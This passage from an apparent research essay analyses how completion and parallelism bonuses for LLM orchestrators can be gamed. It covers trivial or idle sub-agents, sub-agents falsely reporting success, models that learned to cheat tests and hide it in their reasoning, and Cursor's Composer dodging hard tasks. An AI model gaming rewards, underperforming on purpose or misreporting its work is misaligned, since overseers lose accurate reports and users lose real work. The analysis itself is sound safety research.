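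Moonshot released K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Outsiders can use them to study how the model delegates, but not to determine which rewards produced that behaviour. 许 (2026) notes in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that the company has not made all of K3's training data, reward models and training pipeline public. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the company's October 2026 model is a further-trained version of K3, so any reward that shaped delegation in K3 may have influenced its successor too.

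### How the training set-up affects the reward

Freezing the sub-agents in *Kimi K2.5* prevents one way of gaming r_finish. If the sub-agents also learned from the completion reward, training could teach them to report success whether or not they had done the work. Frozen sub-agents may still report success wrongly, but no more readily than they did before the orchestrator's training began.

The orchestrator can still learn which requests lead to a report of success. Because it writes the assignments, it has a lot of control over how hard they are. It could learn to assign clear, reasonably sized tasks, as the developers intended, or tasks so easy that no worker fails.

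The *Black Myth: Wukong* run contains an assignment close to that limit. After receiving the 32 analyses, the orchestrator launched nine more sub-agents to extract short clips from the videos. One assignment gives the source file, the start and end times, the save location and the complete command for cutting the clip. The worker has little to do except run the command, which the orchestrator could have done itself. The nine workers can run in parallel, so the division may well have saved time. But a reward based only on the finish rate would give this sub-task as much credit as the analysis of an entire video.

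The Kimi Team used small models as workers at first and switched to larger ones later to make training more efficient. This may also have affected the completion reward. Small models fail at more assignments, so the orchestrator would have had to keep its requests simple early on. When larger workers took over, the finish rate could have risen even if the orchestrator's planning hadn't improved. The Kimi Team don't report finish rates for either stage.

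The training prompts also affect the exploit. They involve tasks that strain a single agent's limits on steps and tool calls, such as analysing long documents and downloading many files. The developers set the limits in critical steps, which count only the slowest worker in each parallel group, so useful parallel work fits within them more easily.

These prompts discourage launching idle workers even without r_finish, because an orchestrator that does so must still do the whole task itself. Suppose the step limit cuts the success rate of working alone from 60% to 30%, while the useful split still succeeds 70% of the time. With only the spawn reward, launching idle workers scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and no longer beats the useful split, which scores 0.76.

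The prompts would be less effective early in training. A split that succeeds 50% of the time would earn 0.56, slightly less than spawning idle workers would. The completion reward at a weight of 0.3 would raise this to 0.785. So the completion reward could still have helped K2.5 through the difficult early stage, but the prompts could instead explain any lack of idle workers later on.

### Results for the trained system

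The Kimi Team plot accuracy and average parallelism during training, and both rise. This is some evidence against pure idleness, since we wouldn't expect launching only idle workers to improve accuracy. It is weaker evidence against padding, because both curves would also rise if the orchestrator learned to divide tasks well while launching a few unnecessary workers.

The plot is also a little ambiguous, because its caption refers to training accuracy while the main text calls the rising curve "cumulative reward". If the curve included the auxiliary rewards, part of its rise could come from those bonuses. The announcement of *Kimi K2.5* has the same inconsistency. Neither version shows how λ₁ and λ₂ changed during the run, which would help show whether parallelism kept growing after the bonuses had faded.

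After training, the Kimi Team compared K2.5 working alone with K2.5 directing sub-agents:

| Benchmark | Working alone | With sub-agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| WideSearch (item F1) | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

The in-house benchmark consists of large jobs such as downloading files in batches, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words. The Kimi Team designed these tasks to benefit from parallel work, so a large gain on them is unsurprising.

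Much of the BrowseComp gain from sub-agents may come from extra context space. The Kimi Team counted an attempt as a failure when the single agent's context overflowed. With a simple method that discards the accumulated history whenever it gets too long, the single agent scored 74.9%. Sub-agents beat that by only 3.5 points, and the BrowseComp figures come from single runs. Each sub-agent could also take up to 100 steps, which gave the multi-agent system far more capacity for searching.

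Moonshot AI gives quite different BrowseComp figures on the K2.6 help page and does not explain the discrepancy there. Accuracy rises from 15.9% with a single agent to 33.3% with sub-agents. Moonshot AI also reports about 40% fewer critical steps than with a baseline method of managing context.

The speed results are stronger evidence. On WideSearch, the speedup grew from about 3 times at a target item F1 of 30% to about 4.5 times at 70%. Over that range, the single agent's running time grew roughly fourfold, while the team's time stayed comparatively short. Idle workers could not have produced this saving, so at least some of the delegation was useful.

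These comparisons show what a trained orchestrator gains from having sub-agents at test time. They don't isolate the effect of r_finish, because that orchestrator had already learned from the task reward, both auxiliary rewards and the specially built prompts. A direct test would train two orchestrators from the same starting point, with λ₂ set to zero for one and everything else unchanged. The developers could then count how many sub-agents in each system sat idle, repeated one another's work or returned reports the orchestrator never used.

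## How completion rewards fail

Because the orchestrator writes the assignments, it can earn a completion reward by asking for things that no worker could fail to do.

### Trivial sub-tasks

An orchestrator can still game a completion reward by giving its workers easy subtasks. In the running example, suppose it launches 20 workers, asks each one to name the capital of a different country, and does the real task alone. All 20 finish, so the rollout earns 0.60 for the task, 0.30 for the launches and 0.30 for the completions. The total is 1.20, compared with 0.985 for the useful split.

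Raising λ₂, the weight of the completion reward, was enough to defeat the strategy of spawning idle workers, but here it increases the trivial strategy's lead. The trivial workers finish all their sub-tasks and the useful split's workers finish three quarters of theirs, so the trivial strategy leads by 0.14 + 0.25 × λ₂. Removing the spawn reward only partly helps, because the trivial strategy still scores higher at any λ₂ above 0.4.

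Padding also earns more reward when the added workers do trivial work. Adding 16 idle workers to the useful split cuts its finish rate to 3 in 20, while adding 16 workers that name capitals raises it to 19 in 20 and brings the total to 1.285.

So far, these failures are theoretical. No published experiment appears to show an orchestrator gaming a completion reward for sub-agents during training, and Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, reports no such case. The survey does list overfitting to solvable sub-tasks among the main hacking risks when each agent has its own reward.

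The nearest measured case is a student project, *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, in which Wheeler and Lofwall trained a tiny network to direct a frozen code-writing model. At each step, the network chose whether to run the tests, stop or do something else. When it was trained with a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps, the system solved none of the held-out problems in any of the five training runs. The network ran the tests far more often than one whose reward took costs into account (31% of actions against 8%) and chose to stop less often (4% against 19%). The set-up resembles an orchestrator with a frozen worker, although the network never divides a task.

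One fix is to stop the orchestrator from deciding what counts as a sub-task. For the table of 40 companies, the developers could list the 200 cells in advance and reward the share that the workers fill correctly. Naming capitals would then earn nothing. This works only when the developers know the sub-tasks beforehand, which they usually don't for open-ended research.

### Stopping counted as success

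If the software counts a sub-task as finished when the worker stops, the orchestrator can raise the completion reward without assigning trivial sub-tasks. Suppose one of the four workers in the useful split keeps running out of steps. The orchestrator can add "Stop after five steps and report whatever you have" to every assignment. All four workers then stop in time, and the completion reward rises from 0.225 to 0.30. The change raises the expected total reward as long as it lowers the team's success rate by less than 7.5 percentage points.

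Some agents report success whenever they finish, so a completion reward based on their reports would reward every finished run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it can record either "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever they had done.

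AppWorld avoids the problem by running tests on the final state of the apps. The same approach would suit a worker whose job is to change something, for example by creating a file. It is harder to apply to a worker that only returns a paragraph of findings.

### False reports and weak checkers

Relying instead on workers to report whether they succeeded is risky, because many agents claim success when they have failed. Two agent designs sometimes admitted failure on AppWorld, but they claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs with a recorded status. Advani also studied 9,876 customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail domains, 45% to 48% of failures ended with the agent telling the customer that the job was done. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may explain the gap but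 cautions that telecom was the only domain that allowed it.

These agents had failed at their tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents report their work accurately when nothing prevents them from finishing it. They asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably in each model's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, against 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so the rates may well be lower for easier work.

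Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models with sub-agents either required or forbidden. Requiring sub-agents made reviews more complete but did not make reporting more honest. When a review with sub-agents was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

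A completion reward therefore needs a checker that doesn't rely on the worker's claim that the work is done. The checker's false-accept and false-reject rates both matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the false-accept rate as the probability that a checker accepts work, given that the work is wrong. The false-reject rate is the share of good work that the checker rejects.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured false-accept rates of at least 45% and 22% for two established judges of web tasks, and between 1% and 8% for their own checker. Their checker writes criteria from the task alone, before looking at what the agent did, and then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. When a single model call both wrote and scored the criteria, the model tended to tailor them to the agent's behaviour.

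Three other studies allow a comparison of how often checkers accept wrong results and how often they reject correct ones. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a model that judges from screenshots and a set of automatically generated checks in three computer environments. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a checker on retail tasks, which accepted 54 of 137 wrong results and rejected 16 of 92 correct ones. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges based on GPT-6 looked for mistakes in agents' runs. They passed only 1 of 47 failed runs but found fault with 8 of 10 successful ones.

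| Checker and tasks | Wrong work accepted | Good work rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot judge, phone apps | 15.4% | 30.3% | 45.7% |
| Generated checks, phone apps | 16.9% | 15.2% | 32.1% |
| Screenshot judge, desktop software | 27.9% | 25.0% | 52.9% |
| Generated checks, desktop software | 25.9% | 21.9% | 47.8% |
| Screenshot judge, scientific software | 24.8% | 40.0% | 64.8% |
| Generated checks, scientific software | 21.7% | 27.5% | 49.2% |
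| Checker for retail tasks | 39.4% | 17.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 judges | 2.1% | 80.0% | 82.1% |

The sum matters because of how the errors affect the running example. Suppose all 20 idle workers claim success. If a is the false-accept rate and b the false-reject rate, the software counts a share a of their sub-tasks as finished. For the useful split it counts ¾ × (1 − b) + ¼ × a. The difference between the two is

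¾ × (1 − a − b)

The useful split beats the idle workers when λ₂ times this difference is more than 0.14. At λ₂ = 0.3, a and b must add up to less than about 38%. Only the generated checks for phone apps meet this condition. The GPT-6 judges accept almost no wrong work, but they fail the condition because they deny the reward to most good work. A larger λ₂ would raise the limit, but it would also increase the reward for trivial sub-tasks.

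These checkers judged whole tasks, so their error rates on delegated sub-tasks could differ. An idle worker's bare claim of success is probably easier to catch than an honest attempt that went wrong. However, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, notes that optimisation can amplify false acceptances. If a checker wrongly accepts only one kind of bad work, training will make that kind more common, and the false-accept rate will rise even though the checker hasn't changed.

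According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a judge adds the most value when it reads evidence that the worker did not use. If a worker copies a company's revenue from an outdated page and the judge checks the same page, they will agree on the wrong figure.

Judges can miss more cheats when they are told that the code passed its tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) asked models to review code that sometimes cheated its tests, for example by shutting down the test program before it could record a failure. The reviewers blocked most of the cheats, but most reviewers accepted more of them when told in the prompt that all tests had passed. Even reviewers that accepted few or no cheats rejected some genuine solutions.

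Advani found a similar weakness in five models from 2024 and 2025 used as judges. They tended to rate a run as complete if the agent sounded confident, whether or not it had succeeded. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple word-based classifier reached about 0.83, but it would make a poor training reward. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20% to 25% of verdicts from both classifiers and judges, and a model in training could learn to write that way.

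### Duplicates, shares and counts

Even a perfect checker can reward wasted work if it checks each sub-task separately. Suppose 20 workers all look up the revenue of Siemens. Each sub-task is genuine and correctly completed, so the rollout earns 1.20, as it did with the capitals. The software could reward each distinct result only once, but that would also remove the reward for useful double-checking. No one seems to have measured this exploit in training.

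The totals also depend on whether the reward uses the share of sub-tasks finished, as in the running example, or a count divided by the maximum of 20. The table compares them when both auxiliary weights are 0.3.

| Strategy | Total with a share | Total with a count |
|---|---|---|
| One trivial worker | 0.915 | 0.630 |
| Useful split | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| 20 trivial workers | 1.200 | 1.200 |

If the completion reward is the share of sub-tasks finished, one easy sub-task is enough for a perfect score. The useful split earns more than one trivial worker once the orchestrator has learned to do it well, but early in training it earns only 0.785. The orchestrator could therefore settle into serial collapse, doing all the real work itself and giving one worker a trivial task such as naming a capital.

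Rewarding the number of finished sub-tasks gives the orchestrator little for one easy sub-task, but encourages it to create many. Each additional trivial worker earns it 0.015 for the launch and 0.015 for finishing, so it does best by launching as many as it can. The fixed list of 200 cells would solve both problems, because the orchestrator could not cut the list to one easy item or add to it.

### Avoiding hard sub-tasks

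A finish rate also discourages work that is worth trying but likely to fail. Suppose the orchestrator can give its fourth worker either of two jobs. One is a search with a 20% chance of finding a key fact. The other is to put a list of company names into alphabetical order, which always works and contributes nothing. The easy job earns more in expected completion reward:

0.3 × (1.00 − 0.20) / 4 = 0.06

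If finding the fact would raise the team's success rate by 25 percentage points, the search adds 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the expected task reward. The orchestrator therefore scores higher by sorting the list.

Developers at Cursor, which makes a code editor, saw their coding model, Composer, avoid difficult work in this way during training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they trained Composer on the reactions of real users. At first they discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The developers fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

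Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward. The evidence is a company's account of its own product rather than a controlled experiment, and it doesn't involve sub-agents. But it shows that a model can learn to avoid being scored on hard tasks.

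The broken tool calls suggest a way to game completion rewards. Suppose the software excludes crashed workers from the finish rate, which might seem fair if crashes are usually technical faults. If the one failing worker in the useful split crashes, the split's finish rate rises from 3 in 4 to 3 in 3. The orchestrator could then learn to write hard assignments in a way that makes workers crash. Counting every launched assignment removes this incentive.

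Faulty checkers could cause avoidance too. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied models that write programs to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every result for their task. If one type of sub-task had such a checker, no worker could get credit for completing it, and the orchestrator would learn to stop assigning it.

One fix is to reward a thorough search even when it finds nothing. Rosset and colleagues' checker scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got the desired result. An agent that finds the right product but runs into a login wall can get full marks for its work even though the purchase failed. A completion reward could use the score for the agent's work. But the checker would need to inspect the record of searches, because an agent can easily fake a report that it looked everywhere and found nothing.

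### Workers that learn to declare success

Workers that train on the completion reward, unlike the frozen ones in *Kimi K2.5*, could learn to make false claims. Suppose a worker has failed at its sub-task and can either admit this, for a reward of 0, or claim success. The checker accepts a false claim with probability a, which earns 1, and otherwise the worker pays a penalty c. Lying pays off when

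a > (1 − a) × c

Without a penalty, lying increases the expected reward whenever the checker accepts any false claims. To remove that incentive, the penalty must exceed one third of the reward for success at a false-accept rate of 25%, and about 0.65 times that reward at the 39% rate measured on retail tasks.

Training on a faulty checker has produced this kind of cheating in single agents. Hu and colleagues trained four open models on programming problems graded by a test program that submitted code could manipulate. The models had earlier read synthetic documents about how the tests worked, but the training prompts never mentioned cheating. All four models came to pass the faulty tests more often than they passed a stricter evaluator, and known tricks accounted for most of the gap. Two of the models hid or disguised nearly all of their cheating in their written reasoning.

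Hu and colleagues then let orchestrators choose between four coders, one of which had learned to cheat. The orchestrators could see each coder's earlier submissions and its record of passing the faulty tests. Several chose the cheating coder more often than they chose a clean version of the same model when it took the cheater's place. The researchers did not train these orchestrators. Training one on a completion reward would further encourage it to choose workers that always appear to finish.

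The evidence that rewarding honesty directly solves this problem is mixed. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues didn't test what causes this behaviour.

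They suggest one explanation that links false reports to trivial sub-tasks. If a model always completes the tasks it meets in training, the reward never distinguishes doing the work from saying it is done. An orchestrator that assigns only easy tasks would put its workers in this position, and they could look honest until they received a hard task.

### Explorer-Zero: rewarding sub-tasks that software can check

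Despite these problems, there are good reasons to reward sub-tasks. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studied a game in which agents have to cross laser beams to reach an exit. The agents learned much faster when each crossing earned a reward, and learned better the sooner the reward came.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents in a way that prevents several of the exploits above. It trains a proposer, which invents tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. There is no orchestrator and there are no sub-agents. The proposer explores an environment such as AppWorld, announces a task and carries it out. It can declare sub-tasks as it completes them, and the software saves the state of the environment after each one and at the end. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the description of the final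 task.

If the solver's final state matches the saved one, it earns 1. Otherwise it earns a share of the K sub-tasks:

solver reward = number of sub-task states reached / K

The solver can't earn a reward by claiming success, because the software compares states rather than reading reports. It can't choose easy sub-tasks either, because the proposer has already set the sub-tasks.

Partial credit is most useful on tasks that the solver always fails, where a reward for success alone teaches it nothing. With partial credit, failed rollouts all get the same score only if they complete the same number of sub-tasks. Let q_j be the probability that a failed rollout completes exactly j sub-tasks, and let G be the number of rollouts in a group. The probability that a group of failures gives no signal is then

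q₀^G + q₁^G + … + q_K^G

Suppose 50% of failed rollouts complete none of their three sub-tasks, 30% complete one and 20% complete two. The chance that eight failed rollouts all get the same score is then only 0.4%. If 90% complete none, that chance rises to about 43%, so partial credit helps much less when even the first sub-task is too hard.

During training on AppWorld, about 22% of the solver's rollouts earned nothing, compared with 39% in a version without sub-tasks. The larger of the two models tested solved 59.7% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 45.8% without sub-tasks. Liu and colleagues note that removing sub-tasks also changed the tasks the proposer invented, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

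The solver can still earn full reward without completing the final task. If it reaches all K sub-task states but fails the final task, it earns K/K = 1, the same as for success. If only one sub-task is declared, reaching that one state is enough to earn full reward.

The proposer's position is closer to that of an orchestrator, because it earns a bonus for each sub-task that it declares. It could collect this bonus by declaring trivial ones. Liu and colleagues use three safeguards:

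- The proposer also earns a **difficulty reward** of 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the solver's success rate on the final task. This is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails.
- A **redundancy check** withholds the bonus for repeated sub-tasks. Two sub-tasks count as redundant if they change the environment in the same way and their descriptions share more than 60% of their combined words.
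- A **validity filter** keeps a task out of the solver's training if it contains redundant sub-tasks or names an app or object that the proposer never used.

None of these measures how hard an individual sub-task is, so a proposer could still pad a moderately difficult task with easy steps. Liu and colleagues checked for this. The average number of declared sub-tasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training, but the proposer's runs were about as long as in the version without sub-tasks, and a larger share of its actions contributed to the final result. This is good evidence against padding in their system.

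The safeguards would be harder to use on an orchestrator. Applying the difficulty reward to each assignment would require running several workers on every sub-task to estimate its success rate. It would also penalise good delegation. An orchestrator that divides the company table well gives each worker a job that nearly always succeeds, so it would earn a difficulty reward close to zero, just as it would for assigning trivial jobs.

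The redundancy check works poorly on research tasks because looking something up doesn't change the environment, so the check can compare only the wording of the requests. "Find the 2025 revenue of Siemens" and "Find the 2025 revenue of Bosch" share five of their seven distinct words, or 71%, and would count as duplicates. "Look up how much Siemens earned in sales last year" shares only one word with the first request and would count as new work. Explorer-Zero records the value that each lookup returns, so developers could compare those values instead.

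### HIPIF: penalising only clear errors

Giving no reward for sub-tasks also leaves less to exploit. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single agent that sets itself one subgoal after another and replaces the history of each finished subgoal with a short record. The agent decides when a subgoal is complete, so a reward for each completed subgoal would be very easy to farm.

Diao and colleagues instead subtract points for steps that the environment shows to be wrong, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. The agent loses points for:

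- setting a subgoal that involves an object that isn't there;
- repeating an action within the same subgoal and getting the same response;
- leaving out required formatting;
- ending a subgoal on an error message such as "Nothing happens", in a run that otherwise succeeds.

Each step's score is the final task reward minus any penalties for that step, so declaring 20 easy subgoals earns no extra reward. The agent may still be able to avoid a penalty, for instance by declaring a new subgoal before it repeats an action, but this can't raise the score above the final task reward.

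An orchestrator could receive similar penalties for sending a worker to a file that doesn't exist or repeating an assignment that has already failed. But it could avoid all of these penalties by launching no workers, so penalties alone would encourage serial collapse. The developers would still need some reward for delegating, and if they used a spawn reward, the orchestrator could earn it without a single error by having 20 workers name capitals.

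## Limiting the bonus: caps, correctness conditions and fading weights

When developers can't stop a model from farming a bonus, they can limit how much it gains by capping the bonus, paying it only when the final answer is correct, or reducing it to zero during training. Each limit has a drawback, because a bonus that is too small won't lead an unskilled orchestrator to try delegating.

Most experiments on these limits use systems like Parallel-R1, which split up a model's own reasoning on maths problems, so the results may not carry over fully to sub-agents that search the web or write files.

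### Capping concurrency in AsyncThink

*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents AsyncThink, a Microsoft Research system in which one language model acts as both an organiser and its workers. The organiser writes a "fork" tag containing a sub-question and continues its own reasoning while a worker answers it. When the organiser needs the answer, it writes a "join" tag and waits if the worker hasn't finished. The pool has a fixed capacity c, which includes the organiser, so at most c − 1 workers can run at once.

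The reward for each attempt is an accuracy reward plus a concurrency reward with weight λ. Let a_t be the number of threads generating text at step t, and T the length of the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. The average number of active threads is then

η = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T

and the concurrency reward is

R_η = min(η / c, τ) / τ

Chi and colleagues define a_t as the number of active workers, but they must have counted the organiser too in their published figures. They report an η / c of 64.7% with a pool of two, where a single worker could bring it to at most 50%.

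Chi and colleagues capped the reward with the threshold τ to stop the model from hacking concurrency, which they say is usually easier than finding correct answers. With a pool of four and an invented threshold of 0.5, an average of one active thread earns 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Two threads earn the full reward of 1, and keeping three or four busy earns nothing extra.

Because the formula divides by τ, this threshold sets the point where the reward stops growing, and λ sets how much the full reward is worth. If τ is too low, the reward becomes useless. For example, with four threads and τ = 0.25, a model that works alone already earns the full amount.

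A worker counts as active only while it generates text, so one that stops immediately adds almost nothing to η. But η is essentially the speedup ratio from earlier, so duplicated work still raises it. The model also earns the concurrency reward for wrong answers, as long as it uses the tags properly. If the organiser forks more workers than the pool allows, a fixed format-error reward replaces both the accuracy and concurrency rewards. This rules out launching workers in large numbers, whatever the value of τ.

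Chi and colleagues trained versions of their model with and without the concurrency reward. On the AMC-23 maths problems, they used a pool of four, so one active thread is a concurrency of 25%. They also used multi-solution countdown, a puzzle in which the model must find four ways to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The pool there was two, so one active thread is a concurrency of 50%.

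| Version | AMC-23 accuracy | AMC-23 concurrency | Countdown accuracy | Countdown concurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.6% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Trained without the concurrency reward | 71.3% | 26.1% | 85.3% | 61.3% |
| Trained with the concurrency reward | 73.3% | 44.8% | 89.0% | 64.7% |

The AMC-23 results look like a mild case of serial collapse. The model started at 33.3% concurrency and, without the bonus, ended barely above one active thread. On countdown, concurrency rose even without the bonus, so whether a bonus is needed depends on the task. On both tasks, the bonus came with higher accuracy and shortened the longest chain of steps by about a quarter.

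These results support having a bonus, but they don't test the cap. Removing the whole reward also removes the threshold, so a proper test would compare the capped bonus with an uncapped one.

Another experiment by Chi and colleagues illustrates farming better. They added a reward for forking again after a join, hoping that the organiser would build on the answers it had already collected. The reward made training unstable and sometimes led to a fixed pattern of alternating forks and joins, in which the work was almost entirely sequential. They give no figures for this. The pattern plausibly arose because the easiest way to earn such a reward is to fork one worker, wait for it and then fork the next.

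The model can also fall into this pattern without that reward. In one version, Chi and colleagues skipped the initial training on worked examples, and the model learned to fork successfully but kept only one thread active at a time on both tasks. A reward for the number of forks would have encouraged this, while under the concurrency reward the model received no more than it would have for working alone.

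### Paying only for correct answers

Lian and colleagues combine a cap with a correctness condition. Their system, ThreadWeaver, trains the model Qwen3-8B to divide its reasoning into threads. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 + min(0.5 × η, 0.2)

where η = 1 − (tokens on the longest path / total tokens)

This η is 0 when the model reasons sequentially and approaches 1 as it generates more of the text in parallel. Lian and colleagues chose the constants to keep the bonus small compared with the reward for a correct answer, so that the model would not sacrifice accuracy for speed.

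The cap takes effect at η = 0.4, when the total is about 1.67 times the longest path. Redundant threads can reach that ratio just as useful ones can. The invented solutions below start from 10,000 tokens of sequential reasoning. The useful split runs two 4,000-token parts of it in parallel. The other solutions keep the whole sequence and repeat a 4,000-token part of it in extra threads.

| Solution | Longest path | Total tokens | η | Bonus without cap | Bonus with cap |
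|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line of reasoning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful split | 6,000 | 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One redundant thread | 10,000 | 14,000 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Two redundant threads | 10,000 | 18,000 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Seven redundant threads | 10,000 | 38,000 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Two redundant threads get the same bonus as the useful split, though they save no time. The cap removes the incentive to add copies beyond those two.

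Lian and colleagues attribute the lack of clear branch inflation in their model to three things: the model had first learned from good examples of parallel reasoning, each solution had a strict limit of 40,000 total tokens, and the bonus was small and capped.

The cap was probably the least important of these. On AIME24, the trained model's solutions averaged 21,100 tokens in total and 16,900 on the longest path. That gives an η of about 0.20 and a bonus of about 0.10, half the maximum. Adding redundant threads could therefore have increased the typical solution's bonus, so something other than the cap must have kept the model from adding them.

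Some redundancy remained. Lian and colleagues describe a solution in which two threads largely repeated the same calculation to find how many zeros 42! ends in. The answer was correct, so this solution would have earned a bonus in training. They do not report how often such duplication occurred.

Their measurements also show that η can be a poor guide to speed. On AIME25, the total was 1.18 times the longest path on average, but the model was only 1.03 times as fast as one trained to reason sequentially. Lian and colleagues attribute such gaps to the text needed to plan the threads and to repetition between threads that have no access to each other's text. On Minerva Math, another benchmark, the total was 1.14 times the longest path, but the model was 1.53 times as fast.

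Nor do they test the correctness condition separately. The running example suggests that it helps less than one might expect. With both auxiliary weights at 0.3, the 20 workers that name capitals earn 0.60 in bonuses, and the useful split earns 0.285. If the developers pay these bonuses only on success, and finish rates are the same in successful and failed attempts, the expected totals are

20 trivial workers: 0.60 × (1 + 0.60) = 0.96

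useful split: 0.70 × (1 + 0.285) ≈ 0.90

The condition narrows the gap from 0.215 to 0.06, but spawning trivial workers still yields a higher reward. These workers don't interfere with the real task, so the orchestrator gets their large bonus in the 60% of attempts that succeed.

Capping the total bonus at 0.05 reverses the order. Both strategies reach the cap, so the one with the higher success rate scores higher. The useful split scores 0.735 and the trivial workers score 0.63. The next table adds a larger cap and the early stage of training, when the useful split succeeds only 50% of the time.

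| Strategy | Condition only | Condition and cap of 0.05 | Condition and cap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Useful split, early | 0.643 | 0.525 | 0.625 |
| Useful split, after training | 0.900 | 0.735 | 0.875 |
| 20 trivial workers | 0.960 | 0.630 | 0.750 |
| Useful split plus 16 trivial workers, after training | 1.110 | 0.735 | 0.875 |

A cap of 0.05 is too small to make early attempts at delegation worthwhile; the cap has to exceed 0.20. At 0.25, the useful split earns more than working alone from the start, but it earns more than spawning trivial workers only once the orchestrator has learned to do it well. The orchestrator may settle on trivial workers before then, because they earn the most early on.

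The cap also removes the reward for padding, since the useful split earns the same with or without the 16 extra workers. But equal rewards give the orchestrator no incentive to remove those workers, even though they cost money to run.

The correctness condition is most useful on prompts so hard that every attempt fails. No attempt earns a bonus, so training no longer pushes the model towards more workers. The drawback is that the bonus also stops encouraging delegation on tasks the model can't yet do. The condition makes no difference when every attempt succeeds.

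A small bonus with a correctness condition can still change behaviour a great deal, as the jump in parallel paths in Parallel-R1 showed.

### Normalisation can undo a small bonus

Even a tiny bonus can have a large effect if the training software divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four attempts in a group are correct and earn bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The mean reward is 1.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112.

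| Attempt | Reward | Reward − mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 1.01 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1.02 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.015 | +1.34 |

A second group has two correct answers, two wrong ones and no bonuses. The rewards differ from the mean by +0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 turns these differences into +1 and −1. Training would push harder for an extra 0.03 of bonus in the first group than for a correct answer in the second. Without the division, the correct answer would count 33 times as much as the extra bonus.

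Lowering the bonus's weight has no effect on groups in which every attempt succeeds. If the developers cut every bonus in the first group to a hundredth of its size, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the final column would stay the same. Groups like this become more common as the model improves.

A cap offers some protection because it can make bonuses equal. If every attempt in a group reaches the cap, the bonus gives none of them an advantage over the others. But suppose seven of eight attempts work alone, one launches a single trivial worker, and their rewards are otherwise equal. After division by the group's standard deviation, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 whether its bonus is 0.05 or 0.0005. AsyncThink builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, which includes this division. Where developers keep it, the threshold τ can still limit bonus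 farming on easy prompts, but a small bonus weight λ can't.

Lian and colleagues identified this problem in their own training and dropped the division. They compared both versions on AIME24:

| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 79.9% |
| Total tokens | 30,100 | 21,100 |
| Longest path | 18,700 | 16,900 |
| η, calculated from these averages | 0.38 | 0.20 |

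With the division, the model wrote 43% more text and scored higher on η, the measure of parallelism used for the bonus. But its longest path was 11% longer, which made it slower, and it got fewer answers right. Its η was also close to 0.4, the point at which extra parallelism stops increasing the bonus.

This is some of the strongest published evidence of a model pursuing a parallelism bonus to the detriment of its task. The statement that no clear branch inflation occurred therefore fits the final version better than this one. However, the comparison does not show how much of the extra text was redundant, and the 40,000-token limit may have caused part of the lost accuracy by cutting off some of the longer solutions.

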